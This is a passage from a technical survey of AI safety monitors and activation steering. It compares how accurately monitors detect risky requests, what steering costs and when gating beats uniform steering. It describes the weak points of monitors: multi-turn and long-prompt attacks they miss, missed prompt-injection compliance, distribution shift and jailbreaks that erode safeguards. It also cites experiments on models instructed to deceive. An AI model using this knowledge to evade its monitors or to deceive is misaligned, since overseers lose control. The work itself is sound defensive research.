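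In another test, ReGuard could only give advice to a simulated human driver. With its advice, the share of drives that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. It intervened at 62.1% of time steps, so it was guiding the driver most of the time rather than only in emergencies. Its prompt also contained the correct steering action, so the test measured how well it could persuade the driver more than how well it could judge what to do.

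The shopping test is weaker evidence against stopping. An agent could remove up to five items from a cart and had to get the total below $50 before checkout. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, while three smaller Llama models each succeeded with four or five. Refusing to check out would have protected the budget every time, but the test fixed the moment of checkout in advance.

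Many software agents can likewise pause before sending an email or deleting a file. The argument for correction is strongest when the situation keeps changing while the agent waits, as it does for a car. In those cases it supports a fallback that acts rather than stops, but it doesn't show that the fallback should be a steering vector. ReGuard also needs a simulator with reliable outcomes, which Pandya and colleagues acknowledge is missing for many kinds of agent.

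The choice between steering always, steering on detection and stopping the output depends on facts that may differ between products. The case for steering on detection already rests on most of them: how much harm constant steering does, how accurate the monitor is, what effect steering has once it is on, how much damage switching causes and how capable the adversary is. If the monitor misses a case, or an adversary evades it, neither blocking nor steering on detection will trigger. Constant steering still acts, though an adversary may counteract it too. The case for blocking also depends on what happens when the system stops. If stopping is harmless, steering has to offer a more useful answer to be worth using, but if stopping is dangerous, the system needs a fallback that acts.

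## How accurately monitors detect risk

Blocking an answer and steering it when risk is detected both depend on the monitor. The monitor has to distinguish risky text from harmless text, generalize to kinds of input missing from its training data, and detect risk before harm occurs. It can meet one of these requirements and fail another, and most published accuracy figures measure only how well a monitor classifies text similar to its training data.

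### How often the verdict is right

Karnik and Bansal measured how often BRT-Align's monitor correctly predicted whether Llama 2 7B would produce an offensive answer. They tested the monitor's main version, a simpler version that learns only from the final score, and two rival methods, SAP and RE-Control.

| Monitor | Unsafe answers flagged | Safe answers passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BRT-Align, main version | 98.5% | 75.0% |
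| BRT-Align, simpler version | 96.0% | 84.0% |
| SAP | 100% | 0.5% |
| RE-Control | 0% | 100% |

SAP flags almost every answer and RE-Control flags none, so neither is useful as a switch at these settings, although another threshold might have given a better balance. BRT-Align does much better, but its main version still flags a quarter of the safe answers. On one test set, about 141 in every 1,000 of Llama's answers were offensive. At that rate, the monitor would flag 139 of the offensive answers and 215 of the 859 safe ones, so only 39% of its flags would be correct. The labels also come from the offensive-language classifier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the monitors detect other kinds of harm.

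Risky requests are probably much rarer in ordinary traffic. Suppose 1 request in 1,000 is risky, and a monitor has a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. In 100,000 requests it produces

95% × 100 = 95 correct flags

1% × 99,900 = 999 false alarms

and 95 / (95 + 999) is about 9%, so roughly ten in every eleven triggers are mistakes. Catching more of the risky requests barely helps. If the monitor caught all 100, the share would still be about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 49%. A switch for rare risks therefore needs a very low false positive rate, unless false alarms cost almost nothing.

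Researchers often summarise a monitor's accuracy with the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen risky case scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect monitor gives 1. The AUROC covers all thresholds, including many that no operator would use.

McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained monitors on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to recognise conversations that could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical advice. Their preferred type of monitor averaged an AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a false positive rate of 1% on the test data, however, their best activation monitor caught only 43% of the high-stakes conversations, while the best language model they tried as a monitor caught 55%. They conclude that neither could work alone where false positives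 affect users directly, but that the activation monitor could serve as a first filter because it needs little compute. Real traffic would probably be harder to classify, because GPT-4o labelled the conversations and the researchers discarded those it marked as ambiguous.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports an even wider gap for an agent built on Qwen2.5 7B. The agent read tool results that contained planted instructions, and the monitors had to predict whether it would carry them out. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%, it detected none of the 38 cases where the agent carried out the instructions. Other monitors, with thresholds meant to limit false alarms to 10%, raised them in 19% to 20% of cases. Each case covered ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted as a false alarm for that case.

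Gao also calculates how many harmless examples an operator needs to set a threshold with confidence. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among m independent harmless cases. If more than 5% of all harmless cases scored above it, the chance of seeing none of them in the sample would be less than 0.95^m, which falls below 5% at m = 59. By the same formula, limiting the false positive rate to 1% requires 299 cases, and limiting it to 0.1% requires 2,995.

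### Monitors for Gemini and Claude

The best evidence from large deployed models comes from their developers. Kramár and colleagues used several kinds of prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash to test monitors that detect cyberattack requests. The table compares their chosen activation monitor with a simple linear one and with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, prompted to act as a classifier.

| Kind of prompt | Error | Selected monitor | Simple linear monitor | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
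| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary coding requests | False alarm | 0.7% | 1.1% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions | False alarm | 6.7% | 11.4% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | False alarm | 11.5% | 8.2% | 19.7% |
| Harmless, very long prompts | False alarm | 1.2% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Short attack requests | Miss | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Attacks that build up over several turns | Miss | 26.3% | 63.3% | 13.5% |
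| Attack requests inside very long prompts | Miss | 3.0% | 99.1% | 6.1% |

The selected monitor's false positive rate is about ten times as high for harmless security questions as for ordinary coding. Security experts chose those questions because they resemble attacks, but people who defend computer systems ask them too. An operator whose customers work in security would therefore see many more false alarms than the overall average suggests. The monitor also misses more harmful requests when users deliberately try to evade it.

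The simple monitor fails on long prompts because it averages its scores over all tokens. The harmless long prompts average more than 900,000 tokens, and the researchers built the long attack prompts in a similar way. If a 100-token attack request scores 10 per token and 899,900 tokens of surrounding code score −1, the average is −0.999. Taking the highest token score instead would catch the request, but one monitor that did this flagged 44% of the harmless long prompts, because every extra token is another chance of a high score. The selected monitor averages scores within ten-token windows and uses the highest average.

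Anthropic's safeguards against helping with weapons of mass destruction have lower published error rates. Cunningham and colleagues measured a flag rate of 0.05%, and since nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much higher. Most flags could still be wrong. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges really sought help with such a weapon, the system would flag about 50 exchanges for each real case, and at most one of those flags would be correct.

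The share of real misuse that the system misses is unknown, because nobody has labelled a month of traffic. The researchers instead used about 7,000 exchanges in which human testers had tried to extract weapons information from a model. A linear monitor that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4 missed about 1.4% of the attacks, at a threshold that refused 0.1% of a public set of conversations. Monitors that read fewer layers missed more. The linear monitor also flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the separate classifier models did. The researchers acknowledge that the 1.4% may be too low, because they counted an attack as stopped if the monitor flagged it at any point, even if the model had already written something harmful.

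### One answer, hundreds of verdicts

A monitor that scores an answer while the model writes it has a new chance of a false alarm at every token. If that chance is 0.1% and the tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in a 500-token answer is

1 − 0.999^500 = 39%

To bring this down to 1%, the rate per token would have to be about 0.002%, or one in 50,000.

Real tokens are correlated, because attention draws on much of the same earlier text for each of them and the topic rarely changes from one word to the next. A monitor that wrongly flags one token of a harmless chemistry lesson will probably flag the next one too, so false alarms bunch together in fewer answers. If they always come in runs of 20, a 500-token answer still contains half a false alarm on average but only 0.025 runs, so about 2.5% of answers contain any. Gao gives limits that hold for any pattern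 of correlation. The rate per answer is at least the rate per token and at most that rate times the number of tokens, which here means between 0.1% and 50%.

Correlation also weakens a common remedy. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) describes a monitor that stops an answer only after it has flagged k tokens. If tokens were independent, waiting for a second flag would cut the 39% to 9%. If flags came in runs of 20, waiting would change almost nothing, because the second flag would come right after the first. Averaging over recent tokens, as Anthropic does, has the same weakness. Both methods can also delay correct alarms.

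The rate per token therefore does not determine how many answers a switch will interrupt. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, avoid the problem by setting the threshold on whole answers. For n safe answers, of which the monitor flags k at some point, they choose the most sensitive threshold that satisfies

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate

With 999 safe answers and a target false positive rate of 1%, the threshold may flag at most nine of the answers. This keeps the expected rate at or below 1%, however the tokens are correlated, as long as future answers come from the same distribution as the 999.

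### New kinds of input

That last condition is often not met. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the activations of seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. When the training and test prompts came from the same datasets, the classifiers were right more than 98% of the time. On harmful requests from two other datasets, HarmBench and AdvBench, they were right between 0% and 43% of the time.

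In a test of what the classifiers had learned, GPT-4o replaced the harmful part of each request and kept its form, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The classifiers still flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless requests, depending on the model and the dataset. When GPT-4o then reworded the same harmless requests, the classifiers correctly passed 83% to 100% of them. They had learned the style of a harmful request more than its meaning. They also reacted to alarming words, flagging 40% to 80% of the harmless questions in XSTest. A much simpler method that only counts words and short phrases was 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, so a high score on such data is weak evidence that a monitor recognises harm.

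The training data made this failure likely. In the tests on new datasets, each classifier had seen harmful requests from a single source and harmless ones from Alpaca, so it could separate them by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) used 13 benchmarks and tested on each one after leaving it out of training. Its Llama 3.1 8B monitor reached an AUROC of 0.81 on HarmBench, a much milder failure. The two results are not directly comparable, because AUROC does not depend on a chosen threshold, and part of the collapse that Wang and colleagues saw may come from a threshold that did not suit the new data.

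David and Fomin raised the 0.81 score to 0.91 by adding a short instruction after the user's message that asks the model to classify the input. The monitor reads the activation at the end of the instruction, and the software then removes the instruction from the key-value cache so that it doesn't change the answer. Labelling the classes "A" and "B" worked about as well as "malicious" and "benign". The average gain across datasets was smaller, at most about 4 points. McKenzie and colleagues also improved their monitors by adding as few as 32 examples from the setting where the monitors would run.

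A monitor also receives unfamiliar activations when the developer updates the model. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested 16 public updates. They set the monitor's threshold for a false positive rate of 1%, then switched to the new version of the model without changing the monitor or the threshold. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. The largest increase was from 1.01% to 15.12%. At that rate, if 1 request in 1,000 were risky, fewer than 1% of triggers would come from risky requests.

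The AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, so a developer who checked only that number would have missed the problem. If an update raises every score by the same amount, more harmless prompts exceed the threshold, but the order of the scores, and therefore the AUROC, stays the same. Resetting the threshold on stored harmless prompts returned the false positive rate to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of the study, without any new labels.

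### Warning before the harm

CAST checks the prompt once. That is early enough when the request is visibly harmful, but the timing of a check matters when the risk appears only in the answer.

Activations contain some advance warning of harmful answers. *ForeSight* (2026) uses the activations just after an answer's first token to predict whether the answer will end up harmful, though the signal at that point is weak and mixed with other information. The *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a test on 500 unfinished answers that were still safe. The researchers generated eight continuations of each with Ling-3.0-flash, and the unfinished answers that the monitor scored higher had more unsafe continuations.

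A monitor can learn to estimate the probability that an unfinished answer will turn harmful. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) does this with StreamGuard, a separate language model that reads the text as it appears. To make the training data, four models each wrote four continuations of an unfinished answer, and a classifier scored all 16 for harm. StreamGuard learns to predict the average score, which is 0.25 if four continuations score 1 and the rest score 0. BRT-Align instead learns from a single continuation.

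In a test on 813 unsafe answers, the largest StreamGuard model flagged 92.6% by the end of the first unsafe sentence, flagged 2.5% later, and missed 4.9%. An alarm counted as on time even if it came at the end of that sentence, which was the first sentence of the answer in 91% of cases. A user watching the text appear could therefore have read the unsafe sentence before the alarm.

Karnik and Bansal report that the main version of BRT-Align anticipates harmful completions by 7 to 10 tokens on average, or about half a sentence. However, they give only the average position of the first flag, which fell between the 7th and 12th token of the answer, depending on the model. They don't give the distance from that flag to the offensive words. A monitor can also flag early just by flagging often, and one that flagged everything would always give its warning at the first token.

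De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, compared monitors with random alarms to test whether early alarms were just luck. They studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit, because a loop has a definite first token. They set each threshold so that at most 5% of healthy answers in the validation data raised an alarm. On Apertus 8B and Llama 3.1 8B, the first alarm came before the loop started in more than half of the detected loops, clearly more often than with random alarms. The median alarm was 137 to 232 tokens early. On Mistral 7B, most first alarms came after the loop had started.

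These lead times were measured on loops, so they may not carry over to dangerous answers. The study does show that a high AUROC is not evidence that a monitor gives early warning. On Apertus, monitors at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the best layer flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the loop as the worst layer did. A rule that fired only when an answer reached the length limit had an almost perfect AUROC, even though it fired too late to prevent anything.

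Schirmer and colleagues measured when alarms came on mathematics problems, using a separate model to score each step of a solution. With their method, correct alarms came about halfway through the wrong solutions. More complex methods detected more wrong solutions, but later.

How much advance warning a switch needs depends on its fallback. An operator who holds back each sentence until the monitor has scored it can block a harmful answer without advance warning. Steering may need some, because it leaves the earlier text and the key-value cache in place.

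## What steering costs and how monitor errors change the bill

When the monitor misses a harmful case, it lets through harm that steering would have prevented, while a false alarm can make a harmless answer worse by steering it unnecessarily. How much steering degrades harmless answers largely determines how useful it is to gate steering with a monitor, and this varies greatly with the steering vector, the model and the test.

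### An honesty vector in a 70-billion-parameter model

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) compared uniform steering with two selective methods on Llama 3.3 70B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a user asks the model about a mistake it made in an earlier session, such as overlooking a security hole in a code review. The operator's instructions told the model to report truthfully in one version and to deflect in the other. The researchers trained a linear classifier on the activations from both kinds of answer, and used it to get the steering vector and a boundary between honest and dishonest activations.

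The three methods use the vector as follows:

- **Uniform steering** adds the same multiple of the vector to every token.
- **The target method** leaves a token alone if its activation is on the honest side of the boundary. It moves any other token to a fixed position far into the honest side.
- **The mirror method** also edits only tokens on the dishonest side, but it moves each one in proportion to its distance from the boundary. At a strength of 1 the token would land on its mirror image across the boundary. The researchers used a strength of 4, which carries it further.

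The honesty tests used 112 new scenarios with instructions to deceive, and MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts its stated beliefs. AlpacaEval compared the steered model with the unsteered one, so a win rate of 50% means no loss in response quality.

| Llama 3.3 70B | Unsteered | Uniform | Target | Mirror |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honesty when told to deceive, out of 100 | 24 | 75 | 77 | 62 |
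| Honest answers on MASK | 53.6% | 77.1% | 81.2% | 75.5% |
| AlpacaEval win rate | 50% | about 9% | about 9% | about 42% |
| MMLU accuracy | 82.2% | about 69% | 65.8% | 78.9% |

All three methods made the model much more honest, but uniform steering and the target method made its ordinary answers worse about nine times in ten. The mirror method preserved most of the quality of those answers but increased honesty somewhat less in the researchers' own scenarios.

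The steered text still read well. A separate judge scored its fluency and structure at 87 to 89 out of 100, compared with 95 for the honest, unsteered model. Herbster and colleagues chose each method's layer and strength to maximize honesty while keeping at least 90% of that coherence score. They set no limit on lost capability, so a weaker uniform vector would presumably have done less damage but also produced less honesty. Because the text stayed coherent even when the model lost capability, a coherence check can't replace a test of usefulness.

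Uniform steering also made replies more repetitive in longer conversations. When the researchers steered towards compassion over ten turns, the share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4% to 18% under uniform steering but stayed stable under the mirror method. None of the methods measurably slowed the model.

Steering can be unwelcome even when it works. In Among Us, a game in which hidden impostors have to lie to the other players, steering impostors towards honesty cut their win rate from 51% to 5% with the target method and to 20% with the mirror method. Herbster and colleagues count this as a success at suppressing deception, but a user who wanted a good opponent would not see it as a success.

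### Why the target method saved nothing

The target method steers selectively, yet it lowered AlpacaEval scores as much as uniform steering did. On Llama, the activations for ordinary questions lay around the honesty boundary or on its dishonest side. The classifier was trained only on honest and dishonest answers about the model's own mistakes, so its training did not determine which side a history question would fall on.

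Suppose, to use invented positions, that honest answers average 0.5 along the honesty direction, dishonest ones average −0.5, and the boundary is at 0. Uniform steering at a strength of 4 then adds 4 to every token. If the target is at 4.1, the three methods make these edits:

| Token | Position | Uniform adds | Target adds | Mirror adds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dishonest | −0.5 | 4 | 4.6 | 4 |
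| Neutral | −0.05 | 4 | 4.15 | 0.4 |
| Honest | 0.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The target method moves the neutral token almost as far as the dishonest one, because the size of its edit depends mainly on the token's distance from the target. The mirror method also puts the neutral token on the wrong side but barely moves it, which is the claimed advantage of graded steering.

The problem was specific to this vector and model. When Herbster and colleagues steered Llama towards compassion, the target method lowered its MMLU score by 4 points instead of 16. On a second model, Qwen3.6 27B, the drop was at most 0.6 points for honesty and 2.5 for compassion. When they steered Llama against toxic language, the target method's AlpacaEval win rate was between 44% and 51% at every strength they tested, and the mirror method's was between 49% and 53%. Uniform steering's win rate fell from 37% at a strength of 1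 to 6% at a strength of 3, the strength they had chosen for suppressing toxicity.

Selective editing therefore avoided most of the damage in most of these tests, but it sometimes gave less protection than uniform steering. When Qwen was told to deceive, uniform steering raised its honesty score from 31 to 80, while the target method raised it to 66 and the mirror method to 54.

An operator can check for the Llama problem in advance by running ordinary prompts through the model and counting the tokens that fall on the wrong side. DSAS guards against the same problem during training by using a separate control set.

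### Side effects that capability tests miss

A general-knowledge test can miss changes in how a model treats people. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) applied five steering methods to three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters and measured the effect on behaviours the steering did not target. It used 18 datasets, covering flattery, moral judgement, honesty and reasoning, among others. The table gives the typical size of the unintended change in percentage points, calculated as a root mean square so that large changes count for more and rises don't cancel falls.

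| Purpose of steering | Social behaviour | Moral judgement | Reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Remove refusal | 12.9 | 9.7 | 0.9 |
| Reduce hallucination | 4.2 | 6.9 | 1.1 |
| Reduce bias | 3.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 |

Social behaviour here means flattering users, favouring certain brands, claiming human traits and trying to prolong conversations. A researcher who tested only reasoning would conclude that steering lowered performance by about one point.

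Siu and colleagues measured 990 side effects, of which 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful ones were larger and accounted for 84.3% of the sum of squared changes. Some side effects had no obvious connection to the vector's purpose. For example, steering against hallucination moved one model's political answers 28% to the left and another's 25% to the right.

The reasoning scores held up partly because the researchers discarded any vector setting that changed the model's next-token probabilities on everyday Alpaca instructions by more than a fixed amount. The model also had to answer immediately, with only a single token on multiple-choice questions, so the tests could not detect damage to a long chain of reasoning.

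To test gating, they replaced that filter with a CAST-style check and applied the vector only when the prompt matched. Without either safeguard, the side effects of refusal and hallucination steering often more than doubled. With the gate, refusal steering was as effective as the unfiltered version and had side effects close to those of the filtered one. Gated hallucination steering was usually the most effective version, with only slightly larger side effects than the filtered one. But on Llama 3.1 8B, gated steering against one type of hallucination made the model more biased and partly undid its safety training.

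The gate performed poorly for bias because it triggered steering on prompts that should have been left alone. Siu and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between bias questions and the Alpaca instructions they used to calibrate it. That explanation fits only some of their figures, since the gates for implicit bias on Llama steered on the wrong prompts despite calibration F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97. The gates may instead have responded to the multiple-choice format of the bias questions, which many of the other tests share.

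The largest numbers in the table come from removing refusal, which is the opposite of what a safety switch does. Siu and colleagues did not test adding refusal, because a refusal vector makes models refuse everything. So their hallucination and bias results are a better guide to the side effects of a switch that corrects an answer instead of refusing.

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) tested four models and seven behaviours, and picked the vector with the greatest effect among those that lowered the score on a protected benchmark by at most 1, 3 or 5 points. Vectors within these limits could still damage abilities that the benchmark did not cover.

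### Passing the usual tests and failing under attack

Steering can also weaken a safeguard that seems intact. Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, steered four models of up to 8 billion parameters to reduce over-refusal, using five methods. One of them, partial orthogonalisation, is designed to leave genuine refusals alone. It finds a direction for over-refusal and removes the part that overlaps with the direction for refusing harmful requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, it had the following effects:

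| Test | Before steering | After steering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless but alarming requests answered | 84% | 93% |
| MMLU | 55% | 54% |
| GSM8K | 45% | 47% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 97% | 94% |
| Safe responses to harmful requests with a jailbreak added | 55% | 30% |

The first four rows describe a successful intervention. The last row comes from 2,500 prompts that combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known jailbreaks. Safety on these prompts fell by 5 to 30 percentage points in all 20 combinations of model and method.

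Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason in the activations of Qwen 2.5 7B. A jailbreak moves a harmful request's activations closer to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests also makes it more willing to answer disguised harmful ones. Similarly, they found that vectors that made models rely more on a supplied document also made them easier to mislead with irrelevant text.

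A switch that adds refusal pushes in the opposite direction, so it should not have this fault. The finding matters more for switches that remove refusal when a monitor labels a prompt harmless, and for vectors that an operator leaves on to make a model more useful. It is also another reason to gate steering of any kind, because a vector applied to every prompt may weaken the model's existing defences in answers that nobody thought to test, whereas a closed gate leaves those defences unchanged.

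### When a gate beats uniform steering

A simple model can put the damage and the monitor's errors into the same sum. Let p be the share of requests that are risky, and let TPR and FPR be the monitor's true and false positive rates. A good answer to a harmless request is worth V, and steering destroys a fraction c of that value. An unsafe answer does harm H, and steering fixes a fraction s of unsafe answers. Assume that the unsteered model answers every risky request unsafely. The average loss per request is then

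uniform steering: (1 − p)·c·V + p·(1 − s)·H

gated steering: (1 − p)·FPR·c·V + p·(1 − TPR·s)·H

Both lines use the same c because a conventional gate, as Haider notes, still adds the whole vector whenever it fires. Subtracting one line from the other shows that gated steering is better when

(1 − p)(1 − FPR)·c·V > p(1 − TPR)·s·H

The left side is the damage the gate avoids on harmless answers. The right side is the harm that uniform steering would have prevented on risky requests the monitor misses.

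Suppose there are a million requests, with p = 0.001, FPR = 0.01, TPR = 0.95, c = 0.05 and s = 0.8. Uniform steering damages all 999,000 harmless answers, while gated steering damages 9,990. Gating therefore spares 989,010 answers a 5% loss each, or about 49,450 V in total. However, the monitor misses 50 of the 1,000 risky requests, and uniform steering would have fixed 40 of those. Gated steering is better unless each unsafe answer does more than 49,450 V / 40, or about 1,240 V, of harm. If a good answer is worth ten cents, that is about $124. An offensive remark may well do less harm than this, and working instructions for a weapon could do far more.

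The break-even value of H, in multiples of V, depends strongly on how many cases the monitor misses and on how common risk is:

| True positive rate | 1 in 10,000 requests risky | 1 in 1,000 risky | 1 in 100 risky |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1,240 | 124 | 12 |
| 80% | 3,090 | 309 | 31 |
| 95% | 12,400 | 1,240 | 123 |
| 99% | 61,900 | 6,180 | 613 |

Raising detection from 95% to 99% cuts misses to a fifth, which makes the break-even harm five times as high. If risky requests become ten times as common, the break-even harm falls to about a tenth.

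False alarms hardly matter in this comparison. Raising the false positive rate from 1% to 10% lowers the break-even harm only from 1,240 V to about 1,120 V, since uniform steering already treats every harmless answer as a false alarm. They matter much more when the alternative is not to steer at all. Gated steering beats no steering when

p·TPR·s·H > (1 − p)·FPR·c·V

which in the example means that H has to exceed 0.66 V. At a false positive rate of 10%, H has to exceed 6.6 V. If steering makes the model refuse, so that c is close to 1, the figure is 13 V even at a false positive rate of 1%.

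Measured values of c and s can be far from those in the example. Applying Lee and colleagues' refusal vector to every request in Hermes 2 Pro gives a c of about 0.92 if a refusal is worth nothing. With CAST's measured refusal rates and 1 risky request in 1,000, the gate beats uniform steering unless H is above roughly 6,100 V. The honesty vector was less effective, and the three methods removed between 47% and 60% of the answers on MASK that were not honest. Herbster and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama on risky financial advice until 40.7% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The target and mirror methods reduced that to 24.2% and 20.8%, so s was between 0.4 and 0.5.

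Their target method is an example of a gate that fires on most harmless text. The factor 1 − FPR on the left side of the inequality then approaches zero, so the gate gives ordinary answers almost no protection, even if the monitor has a high true positive rate.

The same arithmetic can compare gated steering with blocking every flagged answer. A block wastes the whole value of a harmless answer but fixes every unsafe answer that the monitor catches. Steering is better when

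(1 − p)·FPR·(1 − c)·V > p·TPR·(1 − s)·H

With the example's numbers, this holds only when H is below about 50 V. Blocking also beats uniform steering at any value of H here, because it removes only 1% of the value harmless users get, instead of 5%, and prevents 95% of the harm instead of 80%. The break-even point of 1,240 V therefore matters mainly when an operator cannot block the output, or when steering fixes more of the unsafe answers than the monitor would catch.

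### Making the edit cheaper

Lowering c weakens the case for a gate. If c is 0.005 instead of 0.05, uniform steering becomes the better choice at about 124 V. Several researchers are trying to lower c by changing the edit itself.

According to *Why Steering Works* (2026), training confines a model's activations to a limited region, and the model becomes less useful as steering pushes them out of it. Vogels, Wong and colleagues (2025) use a similar idea in *In-Distribution Steering* to set the steering strength, α. They record activations from prompts where the model already shows the desired behaviour, and measure each one's distance from their centre, adjusted for how much they vary in each direction. For each token, the method picks the largest α that keeps the steered activation within the distance that covers 95% of those examples. If no α does so, it picks the one that comes closest.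 On an index of steering success, averaged over seven datasets, this method beat a fixed strength on all six models tested.

*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) observes that disturbing some directions does more harm than disturbing others. Its method, COAST, searches for the least disruptive edit that still moves the activation far enough towards the desired direction. *Don't Lose Focus* (2026) traces part of the damage to attention, because steering the query vectors changes which earlier tokens the model draws on. It proposes an edit that limits this change. It also notes that researchers have often tested input-dependent steering only for refusal.

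An edit with fewer side effects makes a gate less necessary but also makes false alarms less harmful, so it helps both always-on and gated steering. An operator could also combine the two, keeping a mild vector always on and adding a stronger one only when the monitor triggers it. The mild vector would give some protection in cases the monitor misses.

### What the calculation leaves out

The value of c depends on what the researchers measured. A value from a knowledge test may leave out changes in flattery, moral judgement and resistance to jailbreaks, and so understate the harm from uniform steering. With a cyberattack monitor, a small total loss may also fall mostly on security professionals, which an average would not show.

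H is an average too, and the requests a monitor misses may be more harmful than those it catches. If the missed requests do three times the average harm, the break-even point in the example falls from 1,240 V to about 410 V. A model also refuses some risky requests without steering. If it refuses half of them, and the monitor catches the other half equally well, the break-even point doubles.

The calculation uses the same steering strength for both designs. In practice, a gate allows stronger steering, which may fix more of the cases that the monitor detects. The calculation also leaves out any damage from switching in the middle of an answer.

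The most doubtful simplification is that steering fixes the same fraction s of unsafe answers however it starts. Herbster and colleagues steered both the prompt and the answer in their main tests. When they steered only the answer, as a switch would if it fired after the model had read the prompt, uniform steering raised Llama's honesty score from 24 to 38 instead of 75. The honest, unsteered model scored 93, so the edit recovered about 20% of the gap instead of 74%. If uniform steering fixes a fraction s₁ and gated steering a fraction s₂, the condition becomes

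(1 − p)(1 − FPR)·c·V > p(s₁ − TPR·s₂)·H

With s₁ = 0.74, s₂ = 0.20 and the other numbers as before, the break-even harm drops to about 90 V. An operator could avoid much of this loss by having the model reread the prompt with steering on, but this would delay the start of the answer.

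## Whether steering works once it is triggered

A Simplex design relies on a verified fallback, such as brakes that always stop the car in time. A steering switch similarly requires the rest of the steered model's answer to be harmless once the monitor fires, whatever the prompt was and whatever the model has already written. Without a proof of this, researchers can only measure how often it holds, and the results range from almost never to almost always.

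### The same detector with different corrections

BarrierSteer computes a new correction for each activation. In an experiment on Gemma 2 9B, Tran and colleagues kept its learned detector but replaced the correction with a fixed difference-of-means vector pointing towards safe activations in one version and directional ablation in another. Without any defence, 19.5% of attacks succeeded.

| Correction | Attack success, always on | Attack success, on when the detector fires |
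| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed vector | 19.0% | 18.2% |
| Directional ablation | 13.6% | 12.5% |
| BarrierSteer | not applicable | 0% |

Missed detections can't explain the failures. BarrierSteer doesn't steer the model until the detector fires, so the detector must have fired during every answer that would otherwise have been harmful. Yet the fixed vector left attack success at 93% of its original level, and ablation left it at 64%.

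Fixed vectors can be stronger than they were in this experiment. Lee and colleagues' refusal vector, when always on, made Hermes 2 Pro refuse 98% of harmful prompts. The zero gives little information about what Gemma wrote instead, because refusals and nonsense both count as failed attacks.

Karnik and Bansal found a similar mismatch between detection and steering when they tested rival methods on Llama 2 7B. SAP flagged every unsafe answer but made only 19% of them safe. RE-Control flagged none of them but made 48% safe, because it applies its edits whether or not it flags an answer.

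### How often BRT-Align succeeds

BRT-Align did better than both. Karnik and Bansal tested it on prompts that lead to offensive answers without steering. They also measured coherence as the similarity in meaning between the prompt and the answer, so a low value suggests that the answer strayed from the prompt. SAP changed far fewer answers, so its coherence is a rough reference point.

| Model | Offensive answers made inoffensive | Coherence, BRT-Align | Coherence, SAP |
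| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 85% | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Llama 2 7B | 73% | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Ministral 8B | 69% | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 67% | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Falcon 7B | 54% | 0.56 | 0.59 |

Conditional steering failed between 15% and 46% of the time, which is too often for a verified fallback. On Llama, the monitor flagged 98.5% of unsafe answers, so most of the remaining failures must have happened after it triggered steering, and better detection would hardly help.

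The measure of success is also generous, because the classifier that judged the steered answers is the same one whose scores BRT-Align learned to predict. An edit can therefore count as a success by producing text that the classifier misjudges. Some steered answers were clearly better. When a patient in a prompt asked a doctor for advice on self-harm, the steered Qwen2 had the doctor ask why the patient wanted to do this. Other answers were merely inoffensive, such as when Llama replaced a passage about sexual violence with a question about being "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

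A fallback should not create new harm either, and BRT-Align may do so. On the full mix of prompts, 8.0% of Qwen2's answers were offensive without steering and 3.2% were offensive with it. If steering had fixed 85% of the offensive answers and changed nothing else, 1.2% would have remained. For gpt-oss-20b, the share fell from 1.9% to 1.7%, while a similar calculation gives 0.6%. Edits after false alarms may have made some inoffensive answers offensive. Chance may also explain part of the gap, because the full-mix results come from a single training run.

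### Agents that break down

*Agent MechSuits* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) steers agents that operate a computer by typing commands. In each malicious test task, it steers the model at the first harmful step, before the model chooses its command. The edit adds the same amount, α, to each of the ten numbers in the activation that best separate harmful from harmless steps in the monitor. It applies to every token the agent has read so far, so the model reprocesses its whole history with steering on. A second language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, tries about eight values of α, rates each resulting command for safety and usefulness, and keeps the best.

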